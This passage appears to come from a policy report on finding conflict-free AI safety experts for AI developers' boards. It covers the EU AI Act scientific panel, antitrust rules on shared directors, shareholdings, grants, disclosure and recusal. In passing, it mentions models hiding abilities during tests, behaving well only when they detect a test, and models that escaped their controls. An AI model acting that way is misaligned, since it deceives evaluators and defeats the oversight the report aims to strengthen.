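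Multiplying the fractions of experts who remain after each exclusion can make the count too low or too high. If 50 of 100 senior experts work for developers and 20 of the 100 own shares in one, multiplying 0.5 by 0.8 leaves 40 candidates. If all 20 shareholders are among the 50 employees, the correct number is 50, because excluding the employees already excludes the shareholders. If all 20 are former employees who now work elsewhere, the correct number is 30.

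The share of researchers employed by developers also varies with seniority, though the evidence is mixed. Jurowetzki found that high-impact researchers were more likely to move to industry, which suggests that developers employ more than their share of the best candidates. If they employ half of the senior people, the middle case becomes 2,000 × 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 15 people, almost exactly the number of seats. However, older academics leave academia less often than younger ones, and many potential directors are older.

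Someone filling a board seat can avoid the problem by listing candidates by name. A few hundred senior people are few enough to check individually for jobs, shares and funding, and the list shows who fails several tests and who fails only one and could remedy it, for instance by selling shares.

### A real recruitment: the EU's scientific panel

The European Union recently recruited 60 AI experts under an independence rule. They serve on a scientific panel created under the AI Act, the main EU law on artificial intelligence. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, and can formally warn it about a dangerous model.

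*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the EU's scientific panel at 60 people. During their two-year term, members may not work for a provider of AI systems or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The selection criteria in the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) included a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as model evaluation, cyberattacks or the measurement of computing power.

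The rules on money are looser. Applicants had to declare jobs and research funding from the past five years, shares worth more than €10,000 in any one relevant company, and the interests of close family members. The Commission can still appoint someone with a declared interest and keep them out of particular discussions or votes.

An earlier draft of the regulation was much stricter. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), quotes a clause under which experts "shall not have financial or other interests" in a provider. The ICCL wanted the Commission to go further and make anyone who declared a conflict ineligible. Its earlier letter, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, argued that AI companies had funded academia and think tanks so heavily that the Commission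 could not manage conflicts on the panel at all. The final regulation dropped the ban on financial interests. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*, noted significant changes from the draft on conflicts of interest. A fear of finding too few experts would explain the change, but so would lobbying or a wish for simpler rules.

Applications closed on 14 September 2025. Hundreds of people applied, according to *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025). Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, worried less about the number of applicants than about nationality quotas. At least four-fifths of the panel's members had to come from EU countries, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and each of these countries was to have one to three members. Zenner doubted that every small country had an expert ready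 for the work.

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the 60 appointments on 1 June 2026, more than eight months after the deadline. The European Commission's list of members includes:

- Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning;
- Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour;
- Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI;
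- specialists in law, economics and biosecurity.

Most panel members work in academia, and some institutions are heavily represented. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, counted ten of its affiliates on the panel. The University of Cambridge listed three current and two former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

This recruitment partly tests the worked count. The EU did not exclude people for owning shares or taking grants, so the comparison omits those two steps. The middle case then gives 2,000 × 0.15 × 0.81 × 0.25 = 61 people worldwide. The EU filled 60 places, and only 11 of those members came from outside the countries covered by its quota, including two Americans and two Britons. Seven countries, including France and Germany, reached the limit of three members, so the cap may have kept out other qualified people. By this measure, the middle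 case looks too low.

But serving on the EU's panel is a different job from serving as a director. A lawyer or an economist can be an excellent panel member without being able to tell whether a model hid an ability during a test. Panel members advise part-time and share the work among 60 people, which probably makes more experts willing to serve. A large group can also tolerate more conflicts of interest. Zenner argued that ties to industry need not be a problem as long as enough members have none and the group as a whole is impartial. A developer's safety committee may have two to five members, so one member with a conflict could decide a vote.

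The panel has also made it harder for developers to find directors. A paid directorship would almost certainly break the rule on contracts, so a member would normally have to leave the panel to join a board. The panel's work is also important enough that some members would not want to leave. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which models escaped their controls.

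The declarations of interest are still useful for filling board seats. The Commission publishes them with the members' biographies, so a recruiter can check which of the 60 experts who passed one independence test would also pass a stricter one. That would replace two assumptions in the worked count with real data, at least for this group.

### Whether a wider search would end the shortage

The main objection to these estimates is that they consider too narrow a group of people. Security researchers, academics in related subjects, retired employees of AI companies and experts outside the US and UK could all bring relevant knowledge. If boards seriously considered them, the shortage might disappear.

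The objection is strong for academics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) identified 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics by 20,690 authors. If one author in a hundred could judge a frontier developer's risk report and had no disqualifying tie, there would be about 200 such people. If a quarter of them were willing to serve, boards would have about 50 candidates. Much of the recent growth has also been outside the established safety organisations. Of 954 safety papers from two major conferences in 2026, only 150 had a verified link to one of those organisations or their funders.

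The weakness in this argument is that the figure of one in a hundred is a guess. Many authors wrote only one paper, perhaps as students, and about 46% of the papers were purely about ethics, such as fairness or privacy. Even within safety research, few people publish on testing for dangerous capabilities, the evidence that boards see most often. Of 2,328 safety papers from three major conferences since 2019, only 55 were on such testing, while 657 were on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. These numbers understate the work on testing, because much of it appears in reports and blog posts, but a typical safety researcher would probably still have a lot to learn before judging a release.

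An academic can move into AI safety from a nearby field, as Zico Kolter did when he went from robustness research to breaking the safeguards of language models. A board that recruits from such a field should look for someone who has made a similar move, or give a new director time to learn before relying on their judgment.

Security researchers know how to think like an attacker. They could have spotted the flaw in the break-in test described earlier, which gave a model only one try at each task, and they can judge whether a company protects its models from theft. Judging whether a model behaves well only because it has detected a test takes different knowledge. A committee with two expert seats could reasonably give one to a security specialist. But AI developers are hiring security specialists too. In one recent analysis, nearly half of the developers' vacancies on a job board for the field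 called for security skills.

Former employees are the only outsiders who have seen how a frontier developer makes its decisions. If a tenth of the 373 safety staff in Olson's tally left each year, that would be about 37 people, but many would go straight to another developer or start a company. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70% of AI researchers who left academia for industry were still there five years later, so returning to a university is possible but not usual. Those who leave the industry often keep shares, and most would need a waiting period before joining a rival's board.

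Looking beyond the US and UK adds people more reliably. The EU found 49 panel members from the countries covered by its quota. Most of them would probably never have appeared on a Californian company's shortlist. Counting by nationality overstates the gain a little, since some of them work in Britain or the US. Chinese researchers are another large group that Western counts tend to miss, but an American developer that does government work might not be able to show them the confidential evidence a director needs.

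A wider search could therefore find enough people for 14 seats if boards accepted experts who need time to learn, or who know only one part of the evidence well. It would help much less if a board wanted someone with no ties at all who could judge a frontier model alone from the first meeting. A wider search also depends on somebody who can recognise ability in an unfamiliar field, and most of the directors and trustees who make these appointments are not safety experts.

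## Checking a candidate's employers, shares and research funding

Nobody publishes figures on how many safety experts own shares in AI companies or depend on those companies' investors for grants, but a recruiter with a shortlist can ask each candidate. It makes sense to check jobs first, because they are easiest to find, then shares, and then research funding, which takes longest to trace. The questions should also cover the candidate's spouse or partner, because two people who left OpenAI's board had a tie to a rival through their families.

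### Current jobs and the ban on shared directors

Someone who works for a competitor has a reason to want the company to do badly, and as a director they would see its release dates and unpublished test results. Section 8 of the US Clayton Act (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*) forbids one person to be a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time if each corporation's capital, surplus and undivided profits exceed a threshold, which the Federal Trade Commission set at $54,402,000 for 2026.

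The law exempts companies that barely compete. Two corporations may share a director if any of these is true:

- either one's competing sales are below $5,440,200 a year;
- either one's competing sales are below 2% of its total sales;
- both companies' competing sales are below 4% of their totals.

A retailer with $100 billion in sales could therefore share a director with OpenAI even if $1 billion of those sales came from a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT, because that would be only 1% of its sales.

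"Officer" here covers only people whom the board elects or chooses, so a rival's head of safety testing may fall outside the ban if the chief executive made the appointment. A director who was eligible when elected also has a grace period of up to a year if the companies' affairs later change, for example because one enters the other's market.

Section 8 refers to corporations engaged in commerce, whether or not their shares are listed. A Fortune article (2023) on conflicts in technology boardrooms wrongly described it as covering only publicly traded corporations, which would exclude most AI start-ups.

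In Competition Policy International's *Antitrust Chronicle* (2023), Florence Thépot wrote that US authorities had given the ban little attention until very recently, and that the EU has no equivalent. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2026) expects US enforcement to stay at its recent higher level. The usual consequence is an order to end the overlap, so a developer that appoints a safety expert in breach of the ban could lose that director at short notice.

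A CV or university web page usually lists a candidate's current job but often leaves out consulting contracts and advisory board seats. A recruiter should ask for a written list of everyone who has paid the candidate in the past five years, the period the EU used for its scientific panel, and compare the list with the competing-interest statements in the candidate's recent papers. The assumptions behind the estimate of 4 to 100 candidates imply that frontier developers employ between 9% and 37% of technical safety researchers.

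### Obligations to a former employer

Former employees no longer depend on their old company for a salary, but they must still keep its secrets. Suppose a candidate once tested models at Google DeepMind and learned there that a common test for deception misses one kind of failure. If they become a director of another company and its new model passes the same test, they may be unable to tell the other directors why they distrust the result. They could vote against the release without explaining why, or keep quiet and vote with the majority. If they did explain, their old employer might sue them for disclosing a trade secret and the new company for using it.

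Exit agreements can add restrictions. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and its paperwork allowed it to cancel equity they had already earned if they refused. After this became public in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's earned equity and released most former staff from the promise. A recruiter should ask to read the exit agreement, because a candidate may have forgotten a clause or may not be free to describe it.

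More senior experts must have worked for an AI company in the past than work for one now, although nobody has measured this. Paul Christiano, for example, led a research team at OpenAI years before he joined its foundation's board.

### The prospect of a future job

A director who hopes to work for the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. One who hopes to work for a rival may hesitate to support a safety standard the rival would dislike.

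People sometimes move from overseeing a company to helping manage it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic's trust in January 2026 and left in August to become, as Kahn reports, the company's first chief global affairs officer. No public evidence suggests that the job affected anything he did as a trustee, but he went from helping to choose the company's directors to working for its chief executive.

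Public bodies have the same problem. Matt Clifford chaired ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, including some on AI safety. He resigned in September 2026 after taking a job at Anthropic. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that the safeguards meant to let him hold both positions lasted five days, and that members of Parliament wanted to know how the arrangement had been approved.

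Records don't show whether a candidate hopes to work for an AI developer, so a recruiter can only ask. It is useful to ask whether the candidate has discussed paid work with any developer in the past year, because the question has a factual answer and a false one would be grounds for removal. Asking whether they would ever consider such a job is much less useful, since most safety experts could truthfully say yes.

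### Directors who left over other roles

Five departures show how these conflicts arise in practice. The public evidence for the reasons is much better in some cases than in others.

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, left OpenAI's board in March 2023. He explained in a post that his venture capital firm, Greylock, was funding companies that paid for OpenAI's tools, and that he wanted to settle "any downstream potential issues" in advance (Malay Mail, 2023). He also wondered whether the seat might look like a source of economic advantage, according to NECN. Although he had co-founded a competitor, Inflection AI, his stated reason mainly concerned OpenAI's customers.

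Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023) gives a different account of the same departure. People familiar with the situation told Semafor that Sam Altman asked Hoffman to leave and was adamant about it, while Hoffman played down his role at Inflection. In both accounts the issue was a conflict of interest, but they differ on whether Hoffman thought it was serious enough for him to leave.

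Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist, was on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023. She is the mother of four of Elon Musk's children, and in 2023 Musk began building xAI, a direct competitor. Fortune (2026) reports that she wrote about having to leave the board once Musk had started a rival, in a private message that became evidence when he sued OpenAI.

The trial also produced evidence on how the tie affected her conduct. She voted for the 2023 contract under which Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*. Musk later attacked that contract in court, so she evidently did not vote as he would have wished. But Michigan Public's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers pointed to messages that appeared to show her keeping Musk informed of the board's decisions after he had left it.

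Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in 2017, when Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he co-founded, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI. He left in 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. His public disclosures confirm the marriage and her equity in both companies. The claim that he left because of this potential conflict of interest comes from press accounts, but it is plausible. Anthropic later hired him, according to Fortune (2025).

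Jason Matheny left Anthropic's trust in December 2023 because of his work at RAND, according to Anthropic. RAND advises governments on AI and is not a rival developer, but its advice would be easier to attack if its head were also a trustee of an AI developer.

Jay Kreps left Anthropic's board in May 2026 and announced his departure on LinkedIn. His reason is unconfirmed, though loops supposed it was a conflict of interest. IBM's purchase of Confluent, the data company Kreps co-founded and ran, may have created one, because IBM develops its own AI models. Confluent also had business ties to Anthropic, which IBM named among Confluent's partners when describing the purchase. But those ties existed while Kreps was a director, so if there was a conflict, the change of owner better explains the timing of his departure.

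Hoffman is the only one of the five known to have had a senior role at a rival developer while on the board. A check limited to a candidate's own employers would have missed Zilis's and Karnofsky's ties. Hoffman, Zilis and Karnofsky also joined OpenAI's board before Inflection, xAI and Anthropic existed, so a check made only at appointment would have missed all three conflicts. A recruiter should therefore repeat the check every year, and whenever someone close to a director starts a company.

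### What a shareholding is worth

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, or in rights to receive shares later. Shares vest when the employee has worked long enough to own them outright, commonly in stages over four years. Someone who leaves normally loses any unvested shares, which gives them a financial reason to stay. They keep the vested ones, so they can still have a financial interest in a company they left years ago.

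Suppose a director of Anthropic owns 50,000 vested shares worth $83 each, or $4.15 million in total. If the board votes to delay an important model and the share price falls by 20%, the director loses $830,000. Directors of the largest US companies earn roughly $300,000 a year, much of it in shares. If Anthropic paid that amount, the loss would equal almost three years' pay.

The $830,000 loss is about 17% of the total wealth of someone with $5 million, but less than 1% for someone with $100 million. A recruiter should therefore ask what fraction of the candidate's wealth is in the shares, as well as how many shares the candidate holds.

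Owning shares gives a director a financial reason to avoid releasing a dangerous model that could ruin the company, but this incentive can be too weak. Suppose a delay would certainly reduce the share price by 20%, while a release might cause a disaster that reduced it by 80%. The expected losses are equal when the probability of disaster is 25%, because 0.25 × 80% = 20%. At any lower probability, a director who thought only about money would vote to release. Most people would consider even a 5% chance of a disaster on that scale far too high.

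The 20% fall is an assumption, and a short delay might barely move the price. But a delay could reduce Anthropic's funding as well as its revenue. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), and postponing a model could cause Anthropic to miss one. Shareholders would take both losses into account.

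### Shares in a rival

It is tempting to assume that a director with shares in a competitor will always favour delay. The direction depends on why the delay happens. Suppose the same 50,000 Anthropic shares belong to a member of OpenAI's safety committee, who must vote on an OpenAI model:

| What the director expects | Assumed change in Anthropic's price | Effect on the director | Financial incentive |
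|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays because of a fault in its own model, and customers move to Anthropic | +5% | Gains $207,500 | Delay |
| OpenAI delays because of a danger common to all frontier models, and investors expect restrictions on everyone | −10% | Loses $415,000 | Release |
| OpenAI releases the model, it causes serious harm, and governments restrict all developers | −20% | Loses $830,000 | Delay |

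The other directors cannot correct for this by discounting one member's votes for delay unless they know what that member expected investors to do. The second case is the most worrying for safety, because a safety expert should be alerting the board to evidence of a danger shared by all frontier models.

A candidate can also have a financial interest in an AI company indirectly. Google and Amazon both own part of Anthropic, so someone who holds stock in either company has a small stake in Anthropic too. Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%, according to Rijo. Fan and Nguyen describe how the same venture capital firms and large technology companies have invested across the leading AI start-ups. A partner in one of those venture capital firms may have a financial interest in several competitors without personally owning shares in any of them.

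### How to discover shareholdings

Public records help only with shares in the company whose board the person joins. Directors of a company listed in the United States must report their holdings in it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and anyone can read the reports. These reports do not have to include shares in its competitors. For a private company, there is usually no public record of small shareholders.

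Annual statements to shareholders sometimes show a director's indirect ties to the company. The same Fortune article on technology boardrooms gives the example of John Doerr, who was an Alphabet director while he chaired the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. Alphabet disclosed in its 2023 statement that Kleiner Perkins had invested in a medical imaging company alongside Google's venture arm.

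For everything else, the recruiter depends on a signed declaration. It should cover vested and unvested shares, options, interests in venture funds, and shares that a trust or family member holds. It should also cover shares the candidate has promised to charity but not yet given, because a rise in their price would leave the candidate with more to give to causes they care about, even if they gained nothing personally.

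Private companies often restrict share sales, and insiders commonly have to wait several months after a stock market listing before they can sell. A candidate who says they intend to sell their shares should be able to explain when they can.

The estimate of the candidate pool assumes that between 10% and 30% of the remaining experts own shares, but most experts who have worked at a frontier developer probably do.

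### Where the money for safety research comes from

A grant may influence a director because the funder's wealth depends on a developer's share price, or because the people who decide on the next grant care how the director votes. The first effect is easier to calculate and usually smaller.

An institute with a $6 million budget might get 60% of its money from a foundation that holds 30% of its assets in Anthropic shares. If the share price falls by 20%, the foundation loses 6% of its assets. If the foundation then cuts all its grants by the same proportion, the institute loses $216,000, or 3.6% of its budget. But if the foundation decides not to renew the grant, the institute loses $3.6 million. The recruiter therefore needs to know who makes that decision and what they own.

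**Research funders who invested in Anthropic.** Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has long been the largest charitable funder of AI safety research. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and the couple have reportedly moved their stake into a nonprofit vehicle. They could not profit personally from it there, but a higher share price would still leave more money for grants. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led that round and also funds safety research, partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

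**Anthropic's founders and staff.** Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. Not all of these pledges are legally binding. Karnofsky said his wife's pledge to give away 80% of her Anthropic equity was not. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei votes Anthropic shares belonging to two charities. If either charity funded a candidate's work, the recruiter would need to ask whether Amodei also had a say over its grants.

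It helps to know whether any such donor has already sold the shares. Once a charity holds cash, the money no longer depends on how well Anthropic does, although the donor may still care about the company.

**Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund.** In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a fund that will donate to charities and may directly support people harmed by AI, such as workers who lose their jobs. Kahn reports that a May 2026 investment round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and 5% of that is about $48 billion. If even 1% of the fund went to safety research, that would be about $480 million. The fund could quickly become one of the field's main sources of money, and every recipient would have a tie to Anthropic.

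The OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion in October 2025 to health and to making society more resilient to AI's risks. A researcher with one of its grants who joined an OpenAI board would have an unusually direct tie to the foundation, which would have chosen them as a director and could remove them or end their research funding.

**Company gifts and free access.** In 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling superhuman AI, some of it for graduate students. In March 2025 it promised $50 million in grants, computing and model access to research institutions including Harvard, MIT and Oxford. OpenAI and Anthropic both give researchers free credits for their models. A few thousand dollars of credits would rarely influence a researcher. Access to unreleased models is more likely to, because a scientist who studies them may need the developer's permission for every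 new project.

Universities' own dealings with developers can be easy to overlook. Chris Stubbs, the Harvard astrophysicist who joined Anthropic's trust in October 2026, had until that month been the senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. In that role he helped secure access to leading models, including Anthropic's Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). Nothing in the article suggests that he gained personally. Anthropic says in its filing that trustees are meant to be "financially disinterested", and a university's use of a product does not contradict that. But he remains on the faculty's AI committee, so he should probably tell his colleagues about his role on the trust whenever they compare Claude with a competitor.

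Government grants usually raise the fewest concerns about a candidate's independence, though Clifford's case shows that the people who run a public funder can have ties of their own.

### How to trace a grant, and how common such funding is

Papers often list their funders, and Coefficient Giving publishes a database of its grants. US private foundations must file tax returns that list their grants and investments, so a recruiter can check whether a foundation holds shares in an AI developer. Public charities do not have to reveal their donors' names, and donations through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that donors use to give money over time, can be almost impossible to trace. If the candidate runs an institute, the recruiter should ask for its five largest sources of income and when each grant ends.

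Academics commonly receive money from technology companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined the public records of computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Among faculty with traceable funding, more than half had received money directly from large technology companies. Including support from earlier in their careers raised the share considerably. However, people who list their grants may differ from those who do not, and a study of computer scientists at four wealthy universities may overstate the figure for safety researchers elsewhere.

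Specialised safety funding reaches fewer people, judging by the acknowledgements in safety papers. But acknowledgements don't list general grants to an author's employer, which matter most at nonprofits.

### Whether grants influence judgment

Many researchers reply that grants from a broad philanthropic funder do not dictate findings. A foundation that supports dozens of groups has no practical way to supervise their conclusions, and it would damage its own reputation by trying. Its founders may also have invested in an AI developer because they cared about safety.

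Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, yet he has said publicly that the world would pause AI development if the choice were his. He has also argued that nearly everything he advocates would, if it had any effect, be expected to reduce the value of the equity he is exposed to. This shows that a person with very strong ties can hold views that conflict with those ties, but it is weaker evidence of how such a person would vote on a particular release, when the losses would be immediate and would affect family or colleagues.

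The best evidence on the other side comes from medicine. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 studies that compared drug and device research paid for by manufacturers with research that had other funding. When the manufacturer paid, results on whether a treatment worked were favourable 27% more often, and overall conclusions 34% more often. Standard checks of research quality did not explain the difference, so a reader who checked only each trial's methods would have missed it.

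A drug company that funds a trial of its own product has a much more direct interest in the result than a foundation with some Anthropic shares has in the safety research it funds. Philanthropic grants therefore probably influence safety research less than company funding influences drug trials, though nobody seems to have measured the effect of these grants directly. A good test would be to give the same risk report to experts with and without such grants and compare their recommendations.

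Grants can affect which questions researchers study, even if they never change a finding. A funder that prefers work on making models safer to release will produce more experts on that than on the case for stopping. Those experts may be honest and still bring similar assumptions to a board. A recruiter can look for this by asking what a candidate has published that their main funder would not have welcomed.

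Directors also make different decisions from researchers. A researcher can report that a model failed 3 tests out of 50 and leave others to decide whether that is acceptable. Directors have to make that decision, often with incomplete evidence, and personal loyalties can influence a close decision more easily than they can influence a count of failed tests. The reply about findings is therefore reasonable for broad grants, but it does not settle whether a grantee should cast a deciding vote.

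### Three invented candidates

Suppose Anthropic wants a safety expert for its safety and risk committee, and a recruiter has found three people:

| | Professor | Former OpenAI engineer | Head of a testing institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Tenured post at a public university | Self-employed; left OpenAI 18 months ago | Runs a nonprofit with $6 million in annual revenue |
| Shares | $600,000 in an index fund, 8% of it in Alphabet | Vested OpenAI shares worth $3 million, three-quarters of all savings | None |
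| Funding | A Google gift covers a fifth of the laboratory's budget | None | 60% from a foundation with large Anthropic holdings; $500,000 a year from Anthropic for testing |
| Confidentiality | No restrictions | Cannot reveal OpenAI's unpublished test methods | Has seen unreleased models from three developers |

The professor's shares hardly matter. The index fund includes $48,000 of Alphabet stock, so a 20% fall in Alphabet's price would cost the professor $9,600. The Google gift deserves more attention. Google competes with Anthropic and also owns part of it, so a decision that benefits Anthropic could help or hurt Google. The recruiter should find out when the gift ends, who at Google decides whether to renew it, and whether students would lose their places without it.

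The former engineer passes the legal tests, since neither Nasdaq's list nor section 8 of the Clayton Act covers shares in a rival. But if Anthropic delayed a model and OpenAI's value rose by 10%, the engineer would gain $300,000, about a typical director's annual fee. The shares are also most of what the engineer owns. Before going further, the recruiter needs to know whether OpenAI would allow the engineer to sell them and whether the exit agreement restricts criticism of the company.

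Under Nasdaq's rule, the head of the institute cannot count as an independent director, because Anthropic's $500,000 exceeds $300,000, which is 5% of the institute's revenue. A form that asked only about investments would miss this, and the candidate might look the most independent because they have no shares. As a controlled company, Anthropic could still offer them the seat. They might then have to review tests of Anthropic's model that their own staff ran and Anthropic paid for. The foundation's grant is another tie, because it provides most of the institute's income.

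The professor is the best of the three candidates if only their ties are considered. The engineer has one very large financial tie, which selling the shares might remove. The institute head is the strongest expert on the list because of daily experience testing frontier models, but the job that provides this experience also creates the candidate's ties.

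## Deciding which conflicts can be managed and which disqualify

A tie should disqualify a safety expert if no remedy can remove it and it would keep them out of the decisions the board most needs them for. Shares in a rival are usually manageable because the candidate can sell them, but a job at a rival is manageable only if the candidate leaves it. A board's options range from requiring disclosure, which leaves the tie in place, to excluding the candidate. Much of the evidence on how these remedies work comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose committees of outside medical experts often include people with ties to drug companies.

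### Disclosure

A director discloses a tie by describing it to the other directors, and sometimes to the public. The director gives up only some privacy, but one who declares $3 million of OpenAI shares still owns them when the board votes. Disclosure helps only if the other directors then treat that director's advice more cautiously or ask for a stronger remedy.

Colleagues may not be cautious enough about advice from a director who has disclosed a conflict. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who had examined the jar closely, advised them. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was high suggested about $20, or about $24 when the researchers told the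 estimators about the incentive. The estimators discounted the advice after the disclosure, but by less than the advisers had inflated it. Advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, or felt freer to exaggerate because the estimators had been warned.

Later experiments gave mixed results. The same three researchers found the effect again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) did not find it, and advisers lied about as often with disclosure as without it. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers refuse the conflict, and more did so when they expected to have to disclose it. Sah (2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias when it reminded advisers of a professional duty to put clients first.

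Unlike these advisers, directors work together for years and can lose their reputations. But a committee with one safety expert resembles the jar experiment because the other members can't examine the evidence as closely as the expert, so they don't know how much to discount the expert's advice.

The FDA's experience suggests that better disclosure does not necessarily lead to stronger remedies. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 FDA committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. In January 2002 the agency began asking members at meetings on specific products to disclose the type and approximate value of each interest. Compliance came close to 100%, but the rates of conflict and recusal barely changed. The new rules did not require members to name a competitor in which they had an interest, and the share of disclosures naming the competitor fell from 54%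 to 1%. An AI developer's disclosure form should therefore ask for company names and amounts, since the other directors could learn very little from an entry such as "shares in a competitor".

### Recusal

A recused director receives no papers on a matter, stays out of the discussion and does not vote. A candidate who agrees to recusal can keep their shares and contracts, so they give up little. The committee loses more, because it has to make that decision without the expert's knowledge.

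In 2005 an FDA committee considered whether muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, could harm the heart. No cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest, and the committee backed the drug. Within weeks Nissen, Wolski and Topol published a new analysis of the trial data in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They found that patients who took muraglitazar died or had a heart attack or stroke about twice as often as those in the comparison groups. The drug never reached the market.

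A safety committee can have the same problem. If its only expert must sit out 30% of decisions, the committee makes those decisions without an expert. Adding a second expert who also sits out 30% reduces that share to 9% (0.3 × 0.3), provided the two experts' recusals are unrelated.

Experts with ties to rival developers usually have to recuse themselves from the same decisions. Suppose a quarter of a committee's decisions depend on what other developers are doing, such as whether to match a rival's release. Two experts with ties to rivals must each sit out 90% of those decisions and 10% of the others. Each expert misses 30% of all decisions (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1). Both are absent for 21% of all decisions (0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.1²), and for 81% of those that involve rivals. Even with a third expert who had similar ties, all three would still be absent for about 18% of all decisions.

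Two experts can have a conflict on the same question even if their ties are to different rivals. Evidence of a danger common to all frontier models could lower the value of every developer, so a director with OpenAI shares and another with Google shares might both have to recuse themselves. A committee would do better to choose a second expert whose conflicts don't involve rivals.

Before appointing someone, a recruiter can go through the committee's agendas for the past year and mark each decision the candidate would have had to sit out because of a conflict. A candidate who would have sat out 30% of the decisions, all on routine contracts, could still be an excellent choice, but one who would have sat out every major release should not get the seat, even if that candidate would have missed only 10% of decisions overall.

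A board can also let an expert join the discussion but not the vote. *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007) reports that the FDA has used limited waivers of this kind. This gives the board the expert's knowledge, but if nobody else on the board can judge the evidence, the expert's account of it may decide the vote anyway. It would be safer for the board to send the expert written technical questions and keep a record of the answers.

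The board should also settle in advance who decides when a director must withdraw. A chief executive with that power could cite a minor tie to exclude a critic just before a close vote. Directors with no stake in the matter or, at Anthropic, the trust that elected the director could decide instead.

Sometimes the recusal can apply to the expert's other job instead, as Christiano's does, which keeps the expert available to the committee.

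### Selling shares and blind trusts

Selling a rival's shares ends the director's financial interest in them, but the director may still be friends with former colleagues, owe the rival a duty of confidentiality or hope to return there.

Selling shares can be expensive. The former OpenAI engineer in the earlier example owned $3 million of OpenAI shares, which made up three-quarters of the engineer's savings. If almost all of that was profit, federal tax at the top rate of 23.8% would come to about $714,000, and California tax could add up to about $400,000 for a resident of the state. The engineer would probably have to pay much of this tax eventually, so selling early costs less than the full tax bill. The lost gains could be larger than the tax. If OpenAI's value doubled after the sale, the engineer would have missed another $3 million before tax, less whatever the proceeds had earned elsewhere.

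Section 1043 of the Internal Revenue Code lets senior federal officials postpone capital gains tax if they sell assets to comply with ethics rules and reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds. Company directors and part-time advisers on FDA committees don't qualify.

Donating the shares usually avoids the tax on the gain, but few people could afford to give away three-quarters of their savings. The charity would also need to sell the shares promptly to end the tie.

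If a candidate cannot sell immediately, the board could set a fixed deadline for the sale and require recusal until then, as long as no major release is due in the meantime.

In a blind trust, a trustee manages the investments without telling the owner what the trust holds. This can work for a varied portfolio of listed shares, because the owner gradually loses track of what is in it. It does little to reduce the conflict of interest for someone who puts in $3 million of OpenAI shares and knows that the trustee may be unable to sell them. Under US government ethics rules, an official with a qualified blind trust still counts as having an interest in the original assets until the trustee has sold them or they are worth less than $1,000. The owner also pays the trustee's fees, and tax when the trustee sells, so an ordinary sale is simpler and more effective for a single large holding.

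### Whether the company may pay a director to sell

A candidate facing a $1.1 million tax bill might reasonably ask the company to cover it. Neither Nasdaq's rules nor Delaware's corporation law forbids this, but the payment would far exceed Nasdaq's $120,000 limit, so the director could not count as independent for three years. A company could call the money a board fee, but that would defeat the purpose of the rule.

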